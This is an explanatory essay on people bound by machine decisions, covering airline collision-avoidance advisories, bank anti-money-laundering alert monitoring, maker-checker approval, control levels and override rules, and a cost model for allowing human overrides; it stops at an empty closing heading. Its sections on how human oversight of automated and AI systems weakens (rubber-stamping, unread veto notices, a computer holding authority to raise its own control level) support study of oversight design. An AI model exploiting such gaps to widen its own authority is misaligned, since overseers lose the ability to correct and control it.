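# When people must follow an AI's decision: safety systems, money-laundering detection and the maker-checker record

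## What it means for a person to be bound by a machine's decision

In some jobs, a person has to carry out a machine's decisions or work within limits that the machine sets. Airline pilots have to climb when a collision-avoidance computer commands it, and bank staff investigate the customers that monitoring software picks. Organisations use this arrangement mostly because the machine reacts faster than a person or can monitor far more at once. It creates some uncertainty about who holds authority and who is responsible for a mistake.

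Two airliners are closing on each other at similar heights. In one cockpit, a computer that tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders announces "Climb, climb", while the air traffic controller tells the pilot by radio to descend. The pilot must climb. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires the crew to follow the computer's command, called a "resolution advisory" or RA, immediately, even against the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. According to procedures from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, controllers do not know about an RA until a pilot reports it, so they can give the opposite instruction without realising.

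At a bank, an analyst might start the day with a queue of forty alerts that software has picked out of several million transactions. Each alert is for a customer whose transactions matched a pattern that may indicate money laundering. The analyst has to review all forty, but may conclude that any of them is innocent. The analyst won't see a launderer whose transfers fell just short of the pattern, because the queue contains only what the software flagged.

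The pilot and the analyst are both subordinate to a machine, in the narrow sense that at the moment of decision they must accept or carry out its output, or its output overrides their own input. This subordination applies to one type of decision, not to a whole job. The resolution advisory (RA) binds the pilot on whether to climb or descend, usually for well under a few minutes. The alert queue determines which cases the analyst must open, but the analyst is free to decide the verdict.

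A person may have to follow a machine's decision because a rule requires it or because the equipment allows nothing else. A rule binds the pilot, who can still physically disobey it. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, a Tupolev crew followed the controller's instruction to descend when the collision-avoidance system's resolution advisory (RA) was to climb, and 71 people died in the collision, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from Europe's air traffic management organisation. The equipment binds the money-laundering analyst, who cannot choose to review a case that the software never displayed.

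Legal vocabulary is a poor guide to whether a person must follow a machine's decision. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) defines a resolution advisory (RA) as an indication "recommending a manoeuvre". The equipment only recommends the manoeuvre, but a separate rule requires pilots to follow it. Whether a person is bound therefore depends on what that person is allowed to do next, which can't be learned from the screen or the vendor's brochure.

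### Advice, surveillance and full automation

A doctor who reads a diagnostic program's suggestion can still prescribe something else, because the suggestion is only advice. A person bound by a machine's decision lacks that freedom. The difference is easy to miss because people can defer completely to a machine that has no authority over them.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, offers useful terms for deference in belief, though not in action. An AI's output is a pre-emptive reason if it replaces a person's own reasons for believing something, and a contributory reason if the person weighs it alongside them. The argument for pre-emption is that if a system reliably outperforms a person, mixing in their own judgement will tend to make them less accurate. Lange rejects this for AI, mainly because such systems are opaque and give few signs that they are failing. He thinks people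 should defer by default, except when the question lies outside the domain in which the system was validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the person knows something the system probably did not take into account.

Subordination determines what a person must do, whatever they believe. A pilot may think the RA is wrong and still have to fly it. A doctor who lets the program settle every diagnosis has given up much independent judgement but is not subordinate, because the doctor could stop at any time. Lange's four situations are useful only to someone who is free to hold back. A subordinate has only the exceptions in the rule, which for the RA means danger to the aircraft.

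In practice, the line between advice and a binding decision is unclear. People may "rubber stamp" what a computer has prepared because they lack the time, context or skill to do otherwise, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out, and some follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. Accepting a machine's output without weighing other evidence is usually called automation bias. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a person can keep the final decision while the system shifts attention, confidence and responsibility enough to shape their judgement. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) calls this informal authority, which a system acquires because users believe it is more competent than they are.

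Having no authority to depart from a machine's output is different from having that authority and rarely using it, and the remedies differ. The Institute for Financial Integrity's *Lessons from the Flight Deck* (2024) retells the case of Amigo Loans, a British lender that used a complex system of predefined rules, with no learned AI, to judge whether customers could afford their loans. The system flagged some applications for manual review, but staff did not sufficiently question what customers had told them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority set a penalty of £72.9 million, then held it back because payment would have caused the firm serious hardship. Amigo's reviewers had authority but made little use of it. People in that position need time, information and a reason to look properly. A person without authority could have all three and still have to follow the output, so the remedy there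 starts with examining the rule that requires it.

Software that watches a worker is a different matter again. A program that counts how many alerts an analyst closes in an hour may be unpleasant to work under, but it decides none of the analyst's cases. It would become subordination if someone connected its output to a command, as with a lorry whose computer blocks the ignition once the driver has used up the permitted hours. (Banking terminology invites confusion on this point. "Transaction monitoring" watches the customers, not the staff.)

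With full automation, no person takes part in the decision. For example, software can decline a card payment while everyone at the bank is asleep. The customer has to live with the result and may have good grounds for complaint, but had no part in making the decision. Money-laundering detection is hard to classify because it is fully automated but also binds a person. The software decides on its own to pass over each transaction, and together those decisions limit an analyst whose job is to find launderers. Nobody on the shift can lift that limit.

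### The moment of decision and command of the arrangement

A person can be bound by a machine's decision in the moment and still control the overall arrangement. Suppose a driver sets a car's speed limiter to 110 kilometres an hour, forgets about it, and later presses the accelerator to go faster. The limiter overrides the driver's input, and the car does not speed up. But the driver chose to use the limiter, set the speed and can turn the limiter off.

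Command here means choosing the system, setting its limits and being able to switch it off. It is close to what the EU's high-level expert group on AI called "human in command", which the law firm Pinsent Masons summarises as including decisions about when and how to use a system, whether to use it at all, and how much discretion people keep while it runs. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) sorts human involvement into design decisions before a system operates, operational decisions while it operates, and review afterwards. Subordination concerns the period when the system is operating, while most of command happens before and after it.

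In organisations, the person who decides that a machine must be obeyed is rarely the person who has to obey it. The European Commission regulation requires turbine aeroplanes above 5,700 kilograms, or authorised to carry more than 19 passengers, to have one of two specified collision-avoidance systems, and it makes operators responsible for procedures and training. So legislators and airlines set the rules for the crew. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority text, the crew may switch off resolution advisories (RAs) only when an abnormal procedure or a performance limit calls for it.

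Banks have a similar structure above the level of the analyst. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, management chooses the filters and thresholds that trigger an alert and should be able to explain them. The compliance officer or senior management should generally approve changes, and someone independent should validate how the system works. A bank can therefore truthfully say that humans are in command, but this doesn't help the analyst handling an alert.

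Some writers think it is not enough for people to control the arrangement under which a machine decides. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) holds that human choices must shape the outcome, and that letting algorithms overrule human adjustments undermines meaningful human control. In high-risk operations such as robotic surgery, it holds that AI should only support a person who makes the final decision. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, by contrast, accepts that where people cannot step in quickly enough, as in an autonomous vehicle, the system may have to make critical decisions itself, even overriding a human decision.

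The disagreement is largely about whether a choice made in advance counts as a human choice that shapes the outcome. It seems reasonable to say that it can. A rule that people write calmly, with evidence about a whole class of situations, may express human judgement better than what a frightened pilot does in five seconds. But this holds only if the people supposedly in command can change the arrangement. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* warns that providers may keep more influence over their systems than they publicly acknowledge, while operators take a disproportionate share of the blame. A bank that has bought a model it can neither explain nor adjust has mostly lost command of it, even if a document names a responsible officer.

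### How a bank looks for criminal money

Goldbarsht, in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System*, defines money laundering as the transfer of illegally obtained money through legitimate channels so that nobody can trace its source. Anti-money laundering (AML) covers the duties of banks and other firms to detect and report it. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the global standards, and countries put them into their own law.

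The bank first identifies and verifies its new and existing customers and forms a view of what their accounts should normally look like. Monitoring software then scans transactions on those accounts and raises an alert when something matches a suspicious pattern. An alert is only a reason to investigate, so an analyst compares the activity with what the bank knows about the customer and closes the alert if an innocent explanation holds up. If suspicion remains, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the national financial intelligence unit, which in the United States is FinCEN. The bank does not have to prove a crime. For suspected laundering, the US duty to report starts at transactions totalling $5,000.

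Whoever sets the alert thresholds decides what the analyst will see. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so people with cash to hide often deposit slightly less. The FFIEC gives the example of a bank whose filter for this trick fires only when a day's cash exceeds $10,000, so a customer depositing $9,500 a day would raise no alert. This is a false negative, meaning suspicious activity that the monitoring missed or that someone wrongly cleared. Lowering the threshold to $9,000 would catch this customer, but it would also flag a restaurant depositing that much after a busy weekend, which is a false positive.

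A review can also start without the software. Cashiers can refer customers who worry them, and a police inquiry can prompt the bank to review an account. The FFIEC also accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction that flows through it.

### One clerk enters, another releases

Banks and finance departments divided authority over decisions long before they used AI. Suppose a company owes a supplier £48,000. A clerk enters the supplier's name and account number, the amount and the date. The payment then waits until a second employee, using a separate login, compares it with the invoice and either releases it or sends it back. The software prevents the clerk from releasing it.

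This is maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle, in which one party prepares a decision and a different party must approve it before it takes effect. It catches typing errors, and it makes theft harder because a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice. It also begins an audit trail, the ordered record from which a third party can reconstruct a decision and the authority for it. Here the trail would show who prepared the payment, who approved it, and when each of them did so.

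The scheme does not require both parties to be human. Software might draft a SAR for an analyst to approve, or it might check an analyst's proposal to close an alert. If no person can release the case without the software's approval, the analyst is subordinate to the software.

### Fixed logic and learned models

Fixed-logic automation follows instructions someone wrote and behaves the same way until someone rewrites them. A learned model gets its behaviour from patterns in data, without explicit programming for each case. Both can bind a person, and they may look identical to the operator.

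TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system airliners have long carried, uses hard-coded rules. Its successor, ACAS Xa, which European rules have allowed since March 2025, is harder to classify. EUROCONTROL explains that engineers use a probabilistic model of the airspace to compute a large table, weighing the benefits of each possible action against its drawbacks, and that the onboard computer looks up the best action about once a second. Nobody writes the table's entries by hand, but the equipment does not learn from its flights, and it is best to treat neither system as learned AI. For bank monitoring, FFIEC distinguishes rule-based systems from "intelligent" ones, which adapt as they accumulate data on customers and their peers.

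Most of the long experience with machines that bind people comes from systems with fixed logic, and only part of it applies to systems that learn from data. The lessons about human behaviour probably do apply. People relax around a machine that is nearly always right, and it is hard to see why they would relax less because it learned its behaviour from data.

Version 7.0 of TCAS II could fail to reverse a command when two aircraft converging in height stayed within 100 feet of each other. Engineers could state that flaw exactly and wrote new logic for it into version 7.1. A learned model usually has no specific rule to correct, and retraining it on one kind of failure can change how it handles other cases. Launderers, unlike pilots using TCAS II, also have a strong reason to study the system and evade it, and Goldbarsht notes that fraud patterns change constantly.

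A learned system's authority must also be justified by its own results. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports on a test of 14 AI models on AML investigations, in which the best model passed 43%. The test measures investigating cases, a different task from selecting alerts, and such scores have been rising quickly. Still, a bank that wanted to bind its analysts to such a model's verdicts could not rely on the argument for making pilots follow cockpit systems.

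A machine's authority should therefore be settled separately for each type of decision. A control level is a recorded statement of who decides, whether the person or the machine may override the other, and in which direction. There are five levels: the machine advises, acts after approval, acts unless vetoed, produces output the person must follow, or acts itself, overriding the person's input if necessary.

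## Control levels: who decides and who can override

The five control levels condense a longer scale from research on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely operate submersible vehicles and their mechanical arms. Communication under water is poor, so it helps if the vehicle's computer can do some of the work itself. The original scale has ten steps, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything.

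| Step on the 1978 scale | What happens | Nearest of the five levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides, and the computer at most carries out the decision | None |
| 2–4 | The computer lists options, suggests one, or selects an action that the person is free to ignore | The machine advises |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | It acts after approval |
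| 6 | The computer selects an action and notifies the person in time to stop it | It acts unless vetoed |
| 7–10 | The computer does the whole job, and the person has less and less right to hear about it | It acts itself |
| No step | The computer decides, and a person must carry out the decision | Its output binds the person |

The scale has no step for a pilot who must follow a resolution advisory (RA). At every step where the computer makes the final choice, it also carries out the action. At step 4, a person may carry out the computer's choice but is free not to. Cases where a machine decides and a person must carry out the decision therefore need a separate level.

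The five levels omit differences in reporting at the top of the scale. At step 7 the computer always reports what it did, at step 8 it reports only if someone asks, and at steps 9 and 10 it decides whether to report at all. Monitoring software might keep a list of the transactions it passes over for anyone who asks, or keep no record. Both count as the machine acting itself, but only the list allows someone to check its work. A control level should therefore come with a note of what the machine has to report.

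A single control level doesn't show which part of a job the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer sets a level for each function.

TCAS II, the fixed-logic collision-avoidance system, is highly automated in gathering and analysing information, while the pilot does the flying. Its level of automation in deciding is harder to place. Based on the equipment alone, it would be around step 4, because it is a rule that requires the pilot to follow the system, and neither scale accounts for rules.

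At a bank, an analyst decides on each alert, but software has already done nearly all the gathering and analysing of information. A high level of automation early in a task can limit a person's later decision, even when that person is free to decide.

The five levels simplify both scales. They merge deciding with acting, and they leave out gathering and analysing information unless someone treats those as decisions. Their advantage is that an analyst or auditor can remember them. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the descriptions of the original levels more seriously than expected.

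### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop and in command

Policy documents tend to describe human involvement with four phrases instead of numbered levels. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, give typical definitions:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** people take an active part in the system's work while it operates.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** people supervise the system and intervene only when necessary.
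- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the system operates without direct human intervention.
- **Human-in-command:** people determine how the system functions at a high level.

A machine that advises or waits for approval usually has a human in the loop, and one that acts unless someone vetoes the action has a human on the loop. Human-in-command doesn't correspond to any single level, because people can be in command whether the machine only advises, acts alone or does something in between.

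Usage of these terms varies a lot. The EU's expert group defined human-in-the-loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, according to a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Under that definition, a person who could intervene every time but never does is still in the loop. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the terms to risk and classify financial fraud detection as human-on-the-loop. Their example of human-in-command, which most people would call human-in-the-loop, is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects an AI system's predictions about safety in a clinical trial.

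None of the phrases specifies whether the person is free to disagree. A pilot who flies a resolution advisory by hand is in the loop, since the aircraft won't climb without the pilot, but has almost no say in the decision. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* uses the phrase "a veneer of human oversight" for an office version of this, in which someone's job is to approve a result that a computer has already determined.

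### A formal test of human involvement

Chiodo and colleagues wanted a definition that a company couldn't satisfy just by putting a person in front of a screen. They borrowed the oracle machine from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute. An oracle machine is an imaginary computer that can pause, send a query to an outside source and continue with the answer. In their version, the outside source is a human, who may be wrong or inconsistent and can stop the machine when it sends a query.

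The test is whether the machine makes any "real queries". The paths a computation might take form a branching tree. A query is real if different answers lead to different branches and those branches don't all have the same set of possible outputs. Stopping the machine doesn't count as an output. So if a program requests an analyst's opinion but would produce the same result whatever the reply, it has not made a real query.

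This gives three classes of arrangement. In trivial monitoring, the machine makes no real queries, and the person can only let it finish or stop it. In endpoint action, the machine makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer becomes the output. In involved interaction, it makes more than one, possibly with no limit set in advance, and later questions can depend on earlier answers. (Mathematicians would call these a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction.)

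Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the classes with a route planner. In trivial monitoring, the planner offers one route, which the driver can accept or reject. In endpoint action, it offers several, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one. In involved interaction, the driver starts with the goal of visiting a sibling. The planner prompts the driver for the time of the visit, what they need to bring and who else is coming, and may suggest taking the train.

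The same differences appear in a money-laundering investigation. An analyst who can only stop an automatic escalation is doing trivial monitoring. One who reads a finished file and chooses whether to close or escalate it is performing an endpoint action. One who has the software trace a payment and uses the result to decide where to search next is in an involved interaction.

Counting questions isn't enough to tell the classes apart. Twenty fixed yes-or-no questions are equivalent, in theory, to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (about a million) options. A person can manage the questions but not the list, so mathematically equivalent arrangements may not be equally usable. Answering questions also doesn't guarantee that the person contributes any judgement. Chiodo and colleagues concede that a machine could ask someone for the sum of one and one and make its output depend on the answer.

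They favour involved interaction because it gives people more influence. It also makes the outcome easier to explain, since each question and answer is a readable point in an otherwise opaque computation. But it makes responsibility harder to assign. If an analyst only approves a finished result, it is clear what the analyst did, but after forty exchanges with the software, someone might read every question and answer in the log and still not know which of them caused a mistake.

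Chiodo and colleagues argue informally that this trade-off is unavoidable, without deriving it from the mathematics. A bank could probably reduce it by breaking an investigation into separate findings. For example, if one named analyst has to sign off on whether a customer's source of funds is plausible, responsibility for that finding stays fairly clear however many searches came before it.

Responsibility can be easy to assign and still be assigned to the wrong person. In 2018 an Uber test car, whose driving software included learned components, hit and killed a pedestrian. The operator could brake or take the wheel but could not otherwise influence the software's decisions, so Chiodo and colleagues class the arrangement as trivial monitoring. The car first warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had allegedly been looking at a phone, and the operator, not Uber, was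 held criminally and civilly liable.

### The direction of an override

A rule that "the analyst may override the system" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the analyst may be more cautious than the system, less cautious, or either. Under a one-way override, a person may only be more cautious. For example, an analyst might be free to escalate an alert that the software rates as harmless, but not to close one that it rates as serious.

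A one-way override produces different errors from a full override. Suppose software misses 20% of suspicious cases and wrongly flags 10% of innocent ones. An analyst who looked at the same cases independently would miss 30% and wrongly flag 5%. With a full override, the analyst's verdict is final, so the bank misses 30% and wrongly flags 5%. With a one-way override, a case goes forward if either the software or the analyst flags it. The bank then misses only the cases that both miss:

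0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6%

It also sends forward every innocent case that either of them flags:

1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145, or 14.5%

The bank catches far more suspicious activity but also nearly triples the share of innocent customers it investigates further. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious each type of error is and how many investigators the bank has.

The calculation makes the arrangement look better than it is because it assumes that the analyst's errors are independent of the software's. They won't be, since an analyst who reads a case through the software's summary will tend to miss what the software missed. The calculation also covers only cases that became alerts. In other cases, a one-way override exists only if staff can open an investigation another way, such as through a cashier's referral.

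A stop button is also a one-way override, since the person can prevent an output but can't replace it. Stopping is cautious only when doing nothing is safe. It is usually safe to hold back a suspicious payment, but a pilot who abandons a climb halfway through a resolution advisory (the collision-avoidance system's instruction) could cause the collision. Freezing an account is cautious about crime, but it is the riskier choice for an innocent customer who has rent to pay. It is therefore better to write the permitted action into the rule ("may freeze, may not unfreeze") than to rely on the word "caution".

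Machines can have one-way overrides too: a speed limiter can hold a car back but can't press the accelerator.

### Six decisions about one alert

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends explicitly including the power to override in an operator's task description and documenting a tie-breaker for when a person disagrees with a system that reports high confidence. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, and banks have guidance on human oversight from bodies such as the Financial Stability Board, but the same details matter in a bank.

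The table below shows how an imaginary bank might set the levels for one money-laundering alert. Fixed rules raise alerts and trigger account restrictions. A learned model recommends closing or escalating each alert and drafts any suspicious activity report (SAR). Another bank could reasonably choose different levels.

| Decision | Control level | Permitted override | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the alert | Output binds the person: an analyst must review it | None: the analyst cannot refuse or delete it | Head of transaction monitoring |
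| Suppress (raise no alert) | Machine acts itself | One-way: staff may open a case that the software passed over | Compliance officer |
| Close the alert | Machine advises | One-way: the analyst may escalate when the model recommends closing | Alert team leader |
| Escalate the alert | Output binds the person | None: the analyst may not close when the model recommends escalating | Alert team leader |
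| File a SAR | Machine acts after approval: it submits its draft once the reporting officer agrees | Either way: the officer may reject the draft, or file without one | Reporting officer |
| Restrict the account | Machine acts unless vetoed: it blocks outgoing payments after 30 minutes | Either way: the duty manager may veto or lift the block, or impose it sooner | Head of payments |

The owner is accountable for how the decision is working, even if someone else makes it. In a real record, this column would list the names of people and their deputies.

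The analyst can overrule the model when it recommends closing an alert, but must follow it when it recommends escalating. If the bank recorded only that "the analyst reviews alerts with AI support", nobody could tell from the record that the analyst is not allowed to clear some customers.

Suppression is where the machine has the most authority, but it is easy to leave out of such a table because nobody clicks a button. The only safeguard in that row depends on somebody outside the software becoming suspicious.

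Each row needs supporting detail. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* offers a template that covers the risk a form of supervision addresses, how humans are involved, the conditions it needs to work, how it might fail and when to review it. For the account restriction, one condition is that the duty manager sees the notice well within 30 minutes. If the notice arrives at three in the morning and goes unread, the machine is acting on its own, whatever control level the bank has recorded.

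### Criticisms of levels

Researchers have criticised levels of automation for decades. In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) reviewed and largely agreed with several objections, including that operators lose track of the situation, that the context changes, and that levels handle trust poorly. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with Kaber that these models' predictions may not match what operators do in complex real systems. A single scale also implies that more automation always means less human control, but a good instrument can increase both.

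*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* traces many of these problems to the assumption that there is a single loop, with the person either inside or outside it. The loop usually has four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. This model comes from the American military strategist John Boyd, who put most of the complexity into "orient", where someone makes sense of what they have observed. Control levels mostly describe deciding and acting, but according to the paper, the failures critics point to mostly happen in orientation.

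An analyst with full authority to close an alert can still misunderstand it, for instance because the software's summary left out the customer's second business. A control level would correctly show that the analyst decided, but not why the decision was bad.

The same paper points out that the label depends on where one draws the system's boundary. It gives the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector. A manager could describe the inspector as overseeing a separate automated process, or describe the line and the inspector as one system with a human in the loop. The equipment and the inspector's work are the same either way, but the choice of description can affect how the company manages them.

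A bank also has to choose whether to count its monitoring software and its analysts as one system. If it does, it can claim to have a human in the loop, even though no human looks at most transactions. This choice is a governance decision that a label such as "human-in-the-loop" hides.

Setting a level for each decision avoids part of the problem. In the table, suppression has its own row, so the bank can't use the analyst's review of alerts as evidence that people review everything. The military does something similar with the Aegis weapon system, which follows preset rules and is not learned AI. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the commander of a ship with Aegis can choose different kinds of control for different anticipated threats. A single level of autonomy would therefore not describe the ship well.

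Separate rows answer the objection about a single loop better than the one about orientation. They don't show whether the analyst understood the case or how one decision affects another. If the software raises too many false positives, analysts may start closing alerts too quickly, even though neither control level has changed. The table also doesn't cover the earlier choices of thresholds and rows. An auditor can ask the person in the owner column about those choices, but the bank still has to record them separately.

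### When to change a level

Raising a decision's control level shifts authority from people to the machine. Human-factors researchers call the power to raise or lower the level invocation authority. According to *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a person or a computer can hold this power, or the two can share it by suggesting changes and approving each other's suggestions. A computer that holds it alone can change how much authority it has, so a bank should think hard before allowing that.

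An update to the system should prompt a review of the control level even if nothing has gone wrong. The EDPS recommends re-evaluating human oversight then because new logic can make operators' earlier training obsolete. Retraining a learned model counts as an update, since the evidence that justified the old control level came from the previous model.

A change in use can matter just as much. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* gives the example of a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger being able to take over in heavy rain. If the owner starts using the same car to transport children alone, that safeguard is gone. A bank that tested its alert model on household accounts should likewise move the model to a lower control level, at least for a while, before using it on shipping companies.

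The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that a system may not hand over control in an unusual case, even when it detects high uncertainty, unless someone has designed it to. Staff therefore need their own way to take back control. The checklist calls for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators halt the whole system if they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. In the imaginary bank, an analyst who noticed that the model was recommending closure for every customer of one branch could suspend the model, and people would decide those alerts until someone had investigated.

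Override rates are useful evidence but easy to misread. Suppose the software needs the duty manager's approval to restrict an account, and the manager approves 990 of 1,000 requests. That might justify letting the software act unless the manager vetoes it. It might also mean that the manager has stopped reading the requests. To find out, someone else would have to review a sample of the cases without seeing the manager's decisions. The EDPS suggests sampling decision logs at a set rate, such as 10%, and including both positive and negative outcomes.

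A high override rate is easier to interpret than a low one. If people must constantly correct a system to prevent harm, the EDPS considers its design deficient and thinks it should not be in production until it is fixed. Moving the system to a lower control level may not be enough, because staff would still be compensating for the poor design.

Sometimes the recorded level is wrong from the start. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, a machine-learning model that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final decision but frequently followed the model, according to the EDPS. The EDPS advises organisations to presume that a system is operating autonomously if operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and to supervise it accordingly. Under that advice, the police would have to either treat the tool as a decision-maker or change the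 work so that officers made the decisions themselves.

It makes sense to have different rules for moving down and moving up the control levels. One person should be able to move a decision down quickly, because the usual downside is delay and extra work. Moving up can expose every later case to the same error, so it should require a second person's approval and evidence from the particular decision.

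## When binding people to a machine's decision can be justified

When an organisation makes a machine's output binding, its staff can no longer act on errors they notice. The usual justification is that they would notice few, because a person who makes worse decisions than a machine is poorly placed to check it.

### The impossible task

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge argued that people monitoring fixed-logic automation in industrial plants and cockpits had been given "an impossible task". Engineers install automatic control because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. The computer takes in more variables than a person can, works faster and applies more exact criteria, so the operator cannot follow its working as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human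 judgement was too weak to make the decision, it is hard to see why it should prevail when the operator disagrees with the computer.

Zerilli and co-authors (2019) extended the argument to machine-learning tools, such as those that estimate for a judge whether a prisoner will reoffend. They divide the problem into four difficulties:

- Capacity: the person can't take in what the machine takes in, or keep up with its speed.
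- Attention: even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log is no cure, since people can copy out readings without taking them in.
- Attitude: after a long run of correct outputs, the person assumes that the next one will be correct too and stops looking for errors.
- Fading skill: someone who only monitors a process gradually forgets how to run it, and is out of practice on the day the machine fails.

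The problem of attitude gets worse as the machine gets better, at least up to a point. People stay alert when a tool is often wrong, and if a machine almost never fails, little harm is done when they stop watching it. The danger is greatest when a machine is reliable enough for people to trust it but still makes harmful mistakes. Zerilli and co-authors therefore hold that, in high-stakes work, an organisation should generally not hand a decision to a machine unless the machine is clearly better at it than a proficient human. Otherwise, they suggest splitting the decision up and automating only the parts where the machine is clearly better. People would then mostly not intervene in those parts.

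The argument assumes that someone who decides less well also checks less well, and this is often false. An analyst who could never have picked one suspicious customer out of a million may still see at once that the "shell company" on the screen is a well-known charity. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (2026) found that even untrained people caught some of the false matches that commercial face recognition software made. People who decide less well than a machine can still check its decisions usefully if they have time, have information it lacks, or make different mistakes. The argument is strongest when the person has only a few seconds and the same information as the machine.

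If a person can't usefully check a machine's output, an organisation that binds them to it has to explain why it hasn't automated the whole job. Bainbridge thought it inappropriate for a computer to give instructions to someone who acts only as a "transducer", a component that turns one signal into another, because the computer could drive a more reliable component directly. The organisation may need someone who can recognise the few exceptions in the rule or take over when the equipment fails. If it has no such reason, it should probably automate the job fully or leave the person free to decide.

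### When an override is worth allowing

Whether to let people override a machine depends on how often they correct its errors and how often they overturn its correct outputs. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that a person corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that a person wrongly overturns. The loss is *M* for each uncorrected machine error, *R* for each wrong override, and *k* for each decision reviewed.

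If the output is binding, the expected cost of a decision is the cost of the machine's errors:

*e·M*

If the person may override it, some errors remain, some correct outputs become errors, and somebody has to do the reviewing:

*e(1 − d)·M + (1 − e)·f·R + k*

Allowing overrides pays only if the second cost is lower than the first, which simplifies to:

*e·d·M > (1 − e)·f·R + k*

The left side is what the person saves by correcting the machine, and the right side is what the person costs. Suppose the machine is wrong 2% of the time, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but wrongly overturns 5% of its correct outputs. Over 10,000 decisions, ignoring the cost of review:

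| | Output binds the person | Person may override |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors left standing | 200 | 100 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overturned | 0 | 490 |
| Total errors | 200 (2%) | 590 (5.9%) |
| Cost if every error costs 1 | 200 | 590 |
| Cost if a machine error costs 10 and a wrong override costs 1 | 2,000 | 1,490 |

Even though the reviewer here leaves 95% of correct outputs alone, review nearly triples the number of errors. The machine produces 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so the reviewer has far more chances to introduce an error than to correct one. Allowing overrides still saves money if a machine error costs more than 4.9 times as much as a wrong override, but the cost of review can easily exceed this saving. For example, if a machine error costs £1,000 and a wrong override £100, allowing overrides saves £5.10 per decision, which covers only a few minutes of a reviewer's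 time.

A better machine makes overrides harder to justify. If the machine is wrong only 0.2% of the time and the reviewer is no worse than before, a machine error must do about 50 times as much harm as a wrong override for overrides to be justified. But the reviewer probably does get worse. The face recognition study found that people's detection of false matches fell by more than half at the strictest security setting, where the software made the fewest false matches. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points to evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate. So *d* falls and *k* rises as *e* falls.

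Telling staff to be more suspicious also won't raise *d* without raising *f*. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, the theory of how people pick out a signal from noise. In that theory, an observer who lowers the threshold for raising an alarm catches more real errors but also raises more false alarms. Better information or training can improve one rate without worsening the other. AI reviewers have the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied language models overseeing other models' work. Giving the overseer a detailed account of how the work was done made it reject more good work, which raised the expected cost from 202 to 300 units when a missed error and a false alarm cost the same. The detailed account broke even only when a missed error cost about fifteen times as much as a false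 alarm.

The calculation has to be done separately for each direction of override, because the costs of a wrong recommendation and a wrong override swap. Suppose that missing a launderer costs a bank 20 times as much as needlessly investigating an innocent customer, and that the reviewer has the same error rates as before. When a model recommends closing an alert, a wrong override leads only to a needless investigation, while a correct one catches a launderer, so the saving is about four times the harm. When the model recommends escalating, a wrong override misses a launderer, and the harm is 98 times the saving. These figures support letting reviewers override the model only to escalate an alert.

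The inequality compares a binding machine with one that people may override, but leaves out the option of having no machine. If people working alone would be wrong 1% of the time, a machine that is wrong 2% of the time shouldn't bind them, however badly they review its decisions. The inequality also treats *d* as fixed, but authority can affect how hard people look. An analyst who can't change the outcome has little reason to read the file. In an economic model by Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, an employer who wants a person to put effort into learning about the options is more likely to give that person the decision, even if the resulting choice is less well aligned.

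### Acting on a better judgement than one's own

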